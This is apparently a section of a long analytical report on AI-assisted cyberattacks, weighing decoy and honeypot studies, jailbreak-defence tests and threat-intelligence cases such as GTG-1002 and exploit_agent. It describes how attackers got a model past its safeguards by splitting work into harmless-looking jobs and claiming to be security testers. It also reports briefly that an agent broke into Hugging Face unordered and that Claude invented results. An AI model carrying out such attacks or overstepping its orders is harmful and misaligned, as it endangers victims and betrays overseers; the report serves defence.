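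Traps work better when the attacker has to pass through them. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) first placed decoys beside a real weakness, a debugging page that leaked a working key. A model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored the decoys, took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests.

Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the service, using an even smaller model and 20 sessions for each:

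| Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak stopped the thefts, and the fake key only added a warning. Few studies of deception include the middle row, in which the leak is removed and no fake key is planted. Without that row, the trap would have appeared to stop the thefts. The models tested were weak, and zero thefts in 20 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, so we can't infer much from the result about how Mythos Preview would have fared. Still, it seems right that the company should fix the leak before it sets the trap.

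A trap can at least keep up with a fast attacker. In a separate test, a login to a decoy triggered an automatic block, so no employee had to read an alert first. The service refused the attacker's next request for records within about 0.3 seconds of the start of the login.

Automatic blocking is riskier now that honest visitors use agents too. Honeypots rely on legitimate users having no reason to touch them. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used a fake one it found instead, and lost its access. The bicycle company could block its supplier's price-collecting agent in the same way, so a short block is safer than a permanent ban.

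*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes a defence in which a model reads a web application's source code before any attack and plants fake pages and credentials where an intruder is likely to look. When a visitor uses one of them, or sends an obvious attack to a spot the model predicted would be weak, a router directs all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site.

| Attacker | Test sites | Real site compromised, no decoys | Real site compromised, with decoys |
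|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 used in the design | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 new | 15 | 0 |

ARTEX is an attack framework that criminals and spies have also used. Some of its runs were invalid, so its result of zero successes against the real sites in the first set is based on 31 sites. Its exploits often worked against the copy, which did not hold the customer data. This happened 14 times on the original 40 sites and 12 times on the new 20. The typical run reached the copy after five or six requests, in under half a minute.

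ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, and in five of those cases its report called something else a decoy. Opus 4.8, the stronger model, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The decoys still protected most of the real sites from Opus 4.8, because the router responds to what a visitor does, regardless of what the visitor believes. This routing should stay effective for longer than planted instructions.

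The defence depends on recognising the attacker's requests, and the router in the experiment was always able to identify them. On the open internet, an attacker who returns from a new address starts again as an ordinary visitor. Fresh identities cause the same problem for any other form of detection. The study also didn't test whether blocking the same visitors would have protected the sites equally well.

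Leaving the real path open seems to weaken the defence. The same study cites AgentTrap, which surrounds a real weakness with fake ones and reduced the attack success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. But AgentSnare, which also leaves the real path open, reported no successful attacks on 15 tasks, so the placement of the decoys can't fully explain AgentTrap's weaker result.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) drops the planted instructions of Pasquini's earlier work. It uses decoy services that require something, such as a written explanation of a change, before they release a prize. Models word these explanations differently, and the researchers used the wording, together with any model name the agent volunteered, to pick the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. Agents instructed to give a false name still left useful clues in their writing. The method needs samples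 from each model it is meant to recognise, so it will go out of date with every release, but a defender can see which models are missing and add them.

### Safeguards on the AI models themselves

When a criminal uses a commercial model, the developer's safeguards also protect the bicycle company. These safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and adding filters that block them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to provide help it should refuse.

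Wang and colleagues also switched this kind of defence on and off. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits. The filters stopped 88% of runs before the agent had used any tools, and in the remaining runs the agent got no further than exploring its environment. But the researchers used the same plain prompt as before, whereas someone who wanted the exploit would have reworded the request and tried again.

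*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who could adapt to each defence. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Human attackers did better, breaking every defence they faced in a competition with more than 500 participants.

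The defences were as strong as they had been at publication, but their first tests had used only attacks prepared without the defence in mind. The near-zero scores were correct for an attacker using those attacks, but almost useless for predicting what a determined attacker would do.

A model can also play the attacker, and then the relative ability of the two models matters. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, with attackers that imitated human jailbreakers. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts success against a given target from the gap between the two. A simple curve of this shape is

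P = 1 / (1 + e^−(k(A − T) + b)),

where A is the attacker's ability, T is the target's, k sets how much the gap matters, and b sets how easy the target is when the two are equal. With k at 1 and b at 0, equal models give a success rate of 50%. If the target stays as it is and attackers gain two points, the rate rises to 88%. If the target gains two points and attackers stand still, it falls to 12%.

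On this account, a safeguard can stop working even if nobody changes it. Criminals with open-weight models half a year behind the best would be at a disadvantage against the newest commercial models, but would have an advantage over the customer-service chatbot that the bicycle company installed two years ago and forgot. A developer whose testers are weaker than the model will also tend to overrate its safeguards. The capability gap can't fully explain attack success, because human competitors defeated every defence in Nasr's study. Attack success also correlated with high scores on social-science questions, so part of the skill may be persuasion.

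Developers' tests have moved some way towards using attackers that adapt. OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks is the older kind of test, and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of its requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement comes from the choice of prompts, because OpenAI had attacker models write them to defeat its earlier models. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker's style, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had kept out of training.

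Withstanding 91.5% of prompts is little protection against a persistent attacker. If a criminal had 20 prompts of this quality and their results were independent, at least one would work 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore also used attackers that read the model's answers and changed their approach, and it counted the model as successful at a budget of n attempts only if it withstood all n. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too. Both tests left out the filters that OpenAI runs around the model, so a real attacker would face more resistance, though one with an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 would face less.

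### What a test result has to state

A defender can reuse a result only if they know who attacked, with what budget, with what knowledge of the defence, and when. The experiments above differ on all four points.

| Test | Attacker | Budget | What the attacker was told | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Seven models | Two hours, one attempt | The flaw and how the target was set up | May 2026 |
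| ExploitBench | Nine models | 300 turns, three runs | The flaw and its patch | May 2026 |
| Rouxii | Three open-weight models | Twelve rounds | Nothing about decoys, or their known signs | September 2026 |
| A Gingerbread House | Opus 4.8, ARTEX | For ARTEX, 20 to 25 minutes and one run | To distrust convenient shortcuts | November 2026 |
| Optional Traps (main study) | One model with 4 billion parameters | Eight requests, 90 seconds | Where to look, but nothing about decoys | November 2026 |

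The attacker's name should include the exact model version and the scaffold. Epoch AI specifies "Mythos Preview (April)" in its comparisons, and a later version with the same name finished more of AISI's test runs. GPT-5.5 gained full control through a V8 flaw only with its own command-line tool. Adaptation can matter more than the model, since a page of advice took the models in the honeypot study from 19% to 97%.

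An experiment also needs a run with the defence switched off, to check whether the attack works without it. In one of Ghifiardi's trials with several agents, nobody stole any records, but only because all 90 attempts to export them went to an address that didn't exist.

The bicycle company could record the decoy study's result together with the test conditions. In November 2026, ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke into 15 of 20 test sites without decoys and none with them. It had one run of at most 25 minutes per site, and the router could always recognise the attacker. If a stronger model appears or an attacker starts changing addresses, the company can then see that the result no longer covers its case.

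## What threat intelligence and exploitation records show

Researchers choose the attacker and the target in a laboratory test, but outsiders learn what criminals choose only when someone catches an attack or finds what it left behind. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, publishes such findings about AI every few months, based on break-ins investigated by Google's incident response firm Mandiant, misuse of Google's model Gemini, and the group's own research.

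Five of the group's reports cover the year to November 2026:

| Report | What Google had seen | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Malware that asks a language model for commands while it runs | Wrote the malware and chose the victims |
| February 2026 | Faster reconnaissance, deception and malware writing | Directed the work |
| May 2026 | A zero-day exploit probably developed with AI, and agents probing targets in East Asia | Planned the attacks |
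| September 2026 | Agents that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours | Broke into a cloud account and assembled the agents |
| November 2026 | A system that turns published fixes into attacks and launches them | Set up the system |

### From malware with a chatbot to teams of agents

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) listed five malicious programs that used AI in new ways. Google had seen three of them in real operations and classed the other two as experimental. The Russian state group APT28 used one of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. The malware sent a language model a fixed request for commands that would collect documents and system information, then ran whatever the model returned. This was the first time Google had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But APT28 gained little new ability, because a programmer could have written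 the same few commands into the malware in advance.

Google's February *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains, which mostly weaken the assumption that skilled attackers are few. The May 2026 edition had stronger evidence of creativity. It described criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day in a popular administration tool. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login step. Fuzzers would probably have missed it, since they look for crashes and this code worked as written. The programmer had included an exception that contradicted their own security rule, which a model can detect by reading the code to work out what it is meant to do.

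Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, though it did not think the model was Gemini. The exploit code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a chatbot to write the code.

The same report said that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that building such a collection of exploits would be impractical without AI. A suspected Chinese group also used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform. One agent recorded what it found out about the target and used that record to choose its next tool.

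By September, agents were doing more of the work between a person's decisions. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) described an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud account and built a team of agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. The agents scanned other systems and collected passwords and keys. They fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. According to CyberInsider, the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

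The change of addresses matters because the cap on persistence discussed earlier holds only while new identities are hard to get. This attacker's agents took new identities automatically, and their traffic came from a legitimate company's addresses. The six-hour figure is harder to interpret because nobody timed a human crew on the same job. For years, criminals have also used ordinary scripts to test stolen passwords. Google acknowledged this in a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*, but said the new systems differ because they make decisions as they go.

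The more immediate problem for the bicycle company is how soon attackers use a stolen password. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) pointed out that automated systems may shorten the time stolen credentials sit unused. Google also found a server running a platform called Recon, which could sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets. If an employee's password leaks, the company may have less time to change it before somebody tries it on the staff login page.

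### The threshold in November

In September, Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. In November, it said it had. It subtitled that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", mainly because of a system that the researchers named exploit_agent.

An automated attack system was found on an exposed server, together with data from victims. It compares the code of widely used software before and after each fix, infers which flaw the fix removed, writes an exploit and runs it, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). Its operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this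 was the first case her group had identified in which an attacker automated all of these steps and gained access to organisations.

"First" here covers only attacks that people intended, because an OpenAI agent had already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer without anyone ordering it to.

Google's claims about autonomy are less clear than the headlines suggest. Mancini (2026), in *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’*, reported that the threat had reached Stage 5 on Google's scale of AI threats, where models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. Yet Google also said exploit_agent worked without a human in the loop. Both statements can be true if a person installs the system and chooses its targets, and the models do everything between the release of a fix and the attempted break-in. That would fit the earlier category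 of a person directing a model that carries out most of the attack.

The threshold also concerns known flaws. According to CyberInsider's account of the September report, Google had not seen anyone automate the whole process of finding and exploiting zero-days. That could still have been true in November, because exploit_agent starts from a published fix. Google's explanation for this choice, reported in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026), is that a public fix limits how much code there is to study, so using models on patched flaws may be more efficient than searching for unknown ones.

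John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, made the same point about attackers in general. They were "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", he said in a statement quoted in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). In the university trial, people and agents also relied mostly on familiar methods. The threat model therefore changes more in its assumptions about speed and scale than in its list of techniques.

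The exploit_agent case supports only limited conclusions, because Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and Matthews reported that some AI-written exploits failed. Such systems also leave noisy traces when they run without restrictions, which for now makes them easier to detect. In the earlier formula, they increase the number of attempts but also raise d. An attacker who can target hundreds of sites at once may accept a higher d if being caught at one site does not jeopardise the other attacks.

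The attacker may not pay for the tokens. Matthews described criminals who ran AI systems on companies' stolen cloud accounts, leaving some victims with more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 runs. Herley's profit condition still applies to such a thief, but the cost C includes only the effort of stealing the account.

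### How much faster attacks have become

Much of the acceleration in exploitation came before agents could carry out an attack. Mandiant's *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. Language models at that time could explain a flaw and write some code, but they were poor at running an attack themselves.

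Suppose a company installs fixes every m days, a flaw becomes public at a random point in that cycle, and the fix comes out the same day. If attacks begin t days later, the chance that the company is still exposed is

1 − t/m, or zero if t is larger than m.

| Attacks begin after | Exposed if fixes are monthly | Exposed if fixes are weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 0% | 0% |
| 5 days | 83% | 29% |
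| 4 days | 87% | 43% |
| 1 day | 97% | 86% |

By this measure, the bicycle company's monthly routine had become an expired defence by 2023, for reasons unrelated to capable agents. If agents now cut the delay from five days to one, the company's exposure rises only from 83% to 97%, but the exposure of a company that installs fixes every week triples. The speed of model attackers may therefore matter most to organisations that had kept up until now.

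A case from August 2026 illustrates how quickly working exploits can now appear. Attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, which manages office printers, before its maker had disclosed them. Riley reported that security researchers then used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, saw a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. GreyNoise believed the attackers had used models to build their exploits. Information Age reported that models had also helped compile the target lists.

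Storm-1175 has sometimes attacked within one day, so four days is not a record. The PaperCut campaign is better evidence of scale than of speed, though criminals also ran mass campaigns before they had agents. The researchers' one-day exploits are better evidence of speed, because they show what someone with a model could do even if these criminals were slower.

Zero-days have become more common too. Otto reported that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026. If zero-days arrived independently at 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about 0.2% of the time, which suggests more than ordinary variation. This is only a rough estimate, because some zero-days arrive together, as the two PaperCut flaws did in a single attack. The count also depends on how hard defenders are looking, and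 they have better models than they had in 2025. It does not separate flaws that attackers found with AI from those they found by hand.

Attackers already moved quickly once inside a network. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average time that criminals took to move from the first machine to another at 48 minutes in 2024, down from 62 minutes the year before. The fastest case took 51 seconds. In the PaperCut campaign, GreyNoise found that the attackers went from one foothold to a domain administrator's account, which controls an organisation's whole network, within minutes. Attackers in the Sophos cases typically needed 3.4 hours to reach the Active Directory server. However, this compares a single intrusion with an average, and the fastest human attackers had probably managed something similar to the PaperCut intrusion.

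Dwell time, the period between a break-in and its discovery, is the least useful of these measures for judging AI. Mandiant's yearly *M-Trends* reports put the median at 416 days in 2011, 10 days in 2023 and 11 days in 2024. Either faster detection or faster attacks could shorten it. When the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom demand, the 2024 median was five days. An agent that copied the customer database in ten minutes and left no ransom note might not shorten dwell time at all, because it is measured until somebody notices the break-in.

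### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released fixes for two flaws that became known as PHP2Shell. This was close to a worst case for defenders because there were a huge number of targets and attackers could use models to study the public fixes.

Otto reported, though, that hundreds of supposed exploits came out within days and that most of them did not work. They were probably AI-generated. Writing something that looked like an exploit had become almost effortless, but writing one that worked on a real server still took skill, a better model or a proper test set-up. An agent with a vulnerable copy of PHP could have checked its own exploit, but evidently many people did not bother. Published exploits are also a poor sample of what criminals have, since someone with a working one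 has a good reason to keep it private.

A count of published exploits is therefore a poor measure of how fast attackers have become. After the PHP fixes, the count would have overstated the danger, because most of the code would have failed on a real server. Companies still have reason to patch quickly, since an attacker needs only one working exploit and can reuse it on every unpatched site. Two months earlier, the PaperCut campaign had reached hundreds of organisations in four days.

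### Honeypots that look for agents

Most of this evidence depends on investigators working out afterwards that a model was involved. A honeypot can test whether a visitor is a model while the visitor is still connected.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up decoy servers and used two tests to tell language model agents from other visitors. They planted instructions in the servers' replies, which a fixed script would ignore but a language model might follow. They also timed the responses, because a person needs longer than a model to read a reply and type the next command. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight possible agents.

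Eight detections, about one per million attempts, are too few to show that any agents were present. If each of the two tests wrongly flagged one ordinary visitor in a thousand, and the errors were independent, both tests together would wrongly flag one in a million, or about eight visitors. The real error rate could be much lower, but these detections cannot establish it because nobody knows for certain who was behind each visit. The result does suggest that agents that would fall for the tests were very rare on such servers in 2024.

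Missed agents are probably the bigger problem today. A honeypot can become outdated as models change, just as the defences it is meant to check can. According to OpenAI's figures, an older model followed planted instructions about eighteen times as often as GPT-6 Astra does, so a honeypot that relied on one such instruction would catch far fewer visits from Astra. If the number of agents on the internet rose eighteenfold while they switched to models like Astra, the honeypot's count would stay about the same, and its owner might conclude that nothing had changed.

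Some agents have no back-and-forth with the server they attack. A system like exploit_agent compares two versions of public code beforehand, then sends a finished exploit. By then the exploit is a script, and it looks like one to the victim. The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* would still work on agents that ignore planted instructions, since an agent has to write something to get past them, but they would not help against an attacker who sends one request and leaves.

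### Attackers who stay out of the records

Every company that sells access to a model can see misuse of that model and little else. Google knows what APT45 typed into Gemini. In 2025 it learned more from an Iranian group, which pasted a script into Gemini that contained the group's control server address and encryption key. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers ran it through Claude. Neither company can directly see what a criminal does with an open-weight model on their own machine.

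Riley's September article reported that Google suspected a China-linked group, UNC6508, of running open-weight models inside its victims' cloud accounts, which would have kept its prompts away from commercial model providers.

Google's other discoveries also depended on attackers' carelessness. The operators of exploit_agent and Recon each left a server exposed, and whoever wrote the May zero-day left a chatbot's explanatory comments in the code, which would have taken a minute to delete. If half of all attackers were careless, and a careless attacker were ten times as likely to be noticed as a careful one, careful attackers would make up only 9% of the recorded cases. The records would then make model attackers look clumsier and noisier than they are. Google's finding that autonomous systems leave obvious traces may partly reflect this bias, because quieter systems would be missing from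 its sample.

Security companies also sell defenses, which creates the opposite bias. On the day of its November report, Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presented the warning together with a product, Google AI Threat Defense. In advising readers to "embrace agentic defense", Hultquist was recommending something that Google offers. Two weeks earlier, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had described "machine-speed intrusions" as a new paradigm. Selling defenses gives Google a reason to publicise threats, but no similar reason to publicise an uneventful quarter.

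These biases do not fully cancel out, because the missing cases mainly affect estimates of the number and skill of model attackers, while commercial interest mainly affects the wording and the choice of examples. The number of days between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack is harder to distort, because several companies can check the dates. The bicycle company would do better to base its patching schedule on that interval than on Google's announcement that the era of autonomous attacks has arrived.

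## Attacks that people ran through a language model

A victim's records show what an attacker did but seldom who decided to do it. But if the attacker rents a model from a company, the company has the attacker's instructions and the model's replies. Anthropic had these records for an espionage campaign it detected in September 2025, which ran largely through Claude Code. It named the group behind the campaign GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it.

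### What the model did for GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reported that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but 30 was the number of targets.

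An operator entered a target, and the group's scaffold divided the attack into small jobs for copies of Claude, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

| Question | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | People |
| Who chose the steps? | Mostly the model, with people approving the riskiest ones |
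| Known or new techniques? | Known, using ordinary public tools |
| How fast? | Several requests a second at the peak |
| What errors? | Invented and exaggerated results |
| How did anyone discover it? | Anthropic noticed the sustained activity on its own service |

People still approved three steps: the move from reconnaissance to the first real attack, the use of stolen logins to reach further machines, and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and getting in, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Copying and sorting a database took the model two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. An operator who did nothing else could have kept about 18 to 30 such jobs going at once, far more than the one or two leads that the bicycle company's threat model assumes.

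The gain appears smaller in the overall figures. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Even if that share took no time, people would still have to do the other 10 to 20%, so each person could do at most five to ten times as much as before. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. He also said that the hardest part was building the scaffold, which people did. The group only had to build it once and could reuse it for all 30 targets.

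Because people kept those decisions, the campaign also followed their working hours. Klein said the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Claude could have continued overnight, but somebody had to be awake to approve the next stage. The assumption that attackers sleep therefore held in this case, but it will probably hold only as long as attackers want to approve each stage themselves.

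The approval points are better evidence that the model was working autonomously than the request rate, which Anthropic treats as proof. They show which choices the operators made and which they left to the model. A rate of several requests a second rules out a person typing each one, but an ordinary program could send them just as fast.

### False successes

Claude also made the campaign harder to run. It reported stolen logins that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. If each check takes ten minutes and one claim in four is true, people spend an average of 40 minutes checking for each real result, however fast the model is.

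Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, and in 2025 it probably was, but a program can test a stolen password in seconds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose workflow retested each finding for working access before adding it to a report. Judging whether a stolen file is worth having is harder to automate, and in these later cases people still reviewed what the models returned.

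### What critics wanted to see

The 2025 report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file names that defenders can search for in their own records. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that investigators usually publish them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report had nothing defenders could act on and that existing products already detected the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners.

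That reply helps the partners, but it doesn't let anyone else verify the account. The omission may matter less than it seems for blocking attacks, because the group used the same public tools as legitimate testers, and finding those tools on a network would have been weak evidence of an attack. Anthropic did publish indicators for several of the cases in its 2026 report.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but asked for details that could not be learned from indicators of compromise. She wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in, and how reliable the output was. The report gives ranges and examples but no count of failed steps, so its figure of 80 to 90% is an estimate by the only company that could see the logs.

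Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use a closely monitored American model when they could run their own, and suggested they wanted attention. They may simply have thought Claude was the best tool available. Anthropic can't tell from its own records whether GTG-1002's choice was unusual.

### An unskilled attacker in 55 countries

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much less capable attacker. FortiGate is a brand of firewall, a device that controls traffic between a company's network and the internet. A Russian-speaking person, or perhaps a very small group, got into more than 600 of these firewalls in over 55 countries. The owners had left the administrators' login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step.

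| Question | The FortiGate campaign |
|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | The attacker, by scanning for open login pages |
| Who chose the steps? | Models drafted plans and the attacker carried them out |
| Known or new techniques? | Known |
| How fast? | Over 600 devices in 39 days |
| What errors? | Plans failed when the target differed from what they assumed |
| How did anyone discover it? | Amazon found the attacker's unprotected server |

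What the attacker did next is better evidence of AI's contribution than the number of firewalls, because it is more surprising for someone of low to medium skill. The attacker broke into the Active Directory systems of several organisations and copied their complete databases of login credentials. They also had a collection of custom software that AWS would normally have attributed to a well-funded team of developers. The number of firewalls comes to about 15 a day, and criminals were guessing passwords with simple programs long before language models.

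AWS had good evidence for its view of the attacker's skill, because the server held the attacker's notes as well as the code. The notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed fixes or closed unneeded connections. The models supplied accurate commands, but the attacker could not repair a failed exploit or think of another approach when a plan did not work.

The attacker moved on to easier victims. A person decided when to stop, so this does not show that the models lacked persistence. Herley's profit condition suggests that the decision was sensible, because when another target costs almost nothing to try, an hour spent on a difficult one could go to several easy ones. This benefits a well-defended company but not a small one with a weak password. Selling something ordinary, such as bicycle parts, would not have protected the small company, because the attacker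 took whatever the scan found.

### An agent inside a cloud account

An agent that reads its own error messages can get past some of the failures that stopped the FortiGate attacker. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that the cloud security firm Sysdig recorded on 10 May. The attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running code in a web browser, and found keys to the victim's cloud account on the same machine. The attacker used those keys to fetch another key, then logged in to a second server and copied an internal database.

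| Question | The marimo intrusion |
|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | Unknown |
| Who chose the steps? | Probably an agent, once the attacker was inside |
| Known or new techniques? | A known flaw, then familiar steps |
| How fast? | About 69 minutes in all, with under two on the second server |
| What errors? | Redundant requests for keys, and perhaps a wrong guess about the database |
| How did anyone discover it? | Sysdig recorded the commands |

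Clark says the attack took less than an hour, but the times in his log run from 18:23 to 19:32. Nothing seems to have happened for 48 of those minutes, between the attacker leaving the first machine and using the cloud keys, perhaps because someone was moving the keys from one tool to another. The attacker first used a stolen key about 62 minutes after starting to collect keys, so any that expired after an hour would have been useless by then.

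The evidence for an agent comes from the sequence of commands. The attacker read a password in one command's output and used it in a later one. The output was divided and shortened in ways that suit a program reading it, and a note in Chinese, meaning roughly "see what else we can do", appeared among commands otherwise in English. A careful programmer could produce any one of these signs, as Clark acknowledges, but the combination makes an agent likely.

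Clark's argument that the agent guessed the database had a table called "credential" is weaker. He reasons that nothing on the server identified the application. But the agent had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds earlier, which is long enough for a model to read the list and may be how it chose the table. That would still suggest somebody or something was choosing steps during the attack, but it would not be a mistake.

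"We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI", Clark said. An AI agent adapts to each target, so two attacks by the same agent may look quite different, which makes it harder for a defender to recognise the second from the first.

### Changing addresses and tools

The attacker sent 12 requests to the cloud service in 22 seconds, from 11 internet addresses. Blocking one address at a time would have achieved almost nothing, but all the requests used stolen credentials for one cloud account, so revoking those credentials would have stopped them all.

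Attackers can now also replace their tools with little effort. Anthropic's 2026 report describes GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation that it links to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the operation's malware. If so, the agents modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Previously, when defenders learned to recognise a spy's tools, people had to write new ones, which took considerable work. Anthropic says that attackers could now, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders can learn to detect them. The report does not say how long each rebuild took, so it is unclear how often GTG-20006 managed this in practice.

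### Novice, criminal group or state

Investigators have long used an attacker's skill as a clue to who was behind an attack. If an intruder had custom tools and dozens of victims at once, they naturally suspected a state or a large criminal group. Anthropic now considers an attack's sophistication an unreliable sign of who carried it out.

Suppose half of all state groups run a campaign of this kind in a year, but only one lone attacker in a thousand does. If there are 100 lone attackers for every state group, state groups run 83% of these campaigns. If language models enable one lone attacker in 20 to run one, the state groups' share falls to 9%, even though they run as many campaigns as before. An investigator who still blamed a state every time would be wrong about nine times in ten.

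Those numbers are invented, but real attackers have also worked alone. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) working alone attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and built a search engine for looking up a political movement's supporters by name. GTG-1002, a state group, broke into only a handful of its 30 targets, but it probably chose harder ones, so the hacktivist's higher success rate doesn't show greater skill. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes another lone attacker, who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries.

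Some groups fit two categories. Anthropic found that a Chinese-speaking espionage operation against about 50 organisations included two undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. One of the operation's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The students might have been novices by experience, but their output looked like a state laboratory's. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether anyone in government was directing them.

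Anthropic's cases can't show how many unskilled people now succeed like this, because it chose the most notable ones and all of them involved its own models. An impressive result no longer rules out a novice, but a lack of skill can still show. The FortiGate attacker's limits became obvious at the first well-defended system, and an intruder who gives up whenever a plan fails may be a novice.

The attacker's software is even weaker evidence of who they are. In July 2026, attackers spent four days in Taiwanese government systems. They mapped 21 systems, broke into 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026). SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that their scaffold combined two open-source agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*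 (2026) mentions a lone Chinese-speaking operator who had used the same framework to scan for flaws. Antoniuk's *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments* (2026) describes a suspected state-linked group that ran Hermes mostly on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with an operator who wrote in Russian. A model can write Chinese for an operator anywhere, so the Chinese note in the marimo intrusion is also weak evidence of the attacker's nationality.

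### Motive, access and risk

Anthropic concludes that intent now separates these classes of attacker better than sophistication does. Three of its cases involved large thefts of personal or company data, and the attackers used the data differently. The hacktivist published people's political ties. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters put a technology provider's data on a public website to force a ransom payment. GTG-20006 read Ukrainian officials' messages and spent several days reverse-engineering a drone company's vision software. But an attacker's intent often becomes clear only after the theft, so considering it is more useful for predicting who would want a company's data than for identifying an intruder during an attack.

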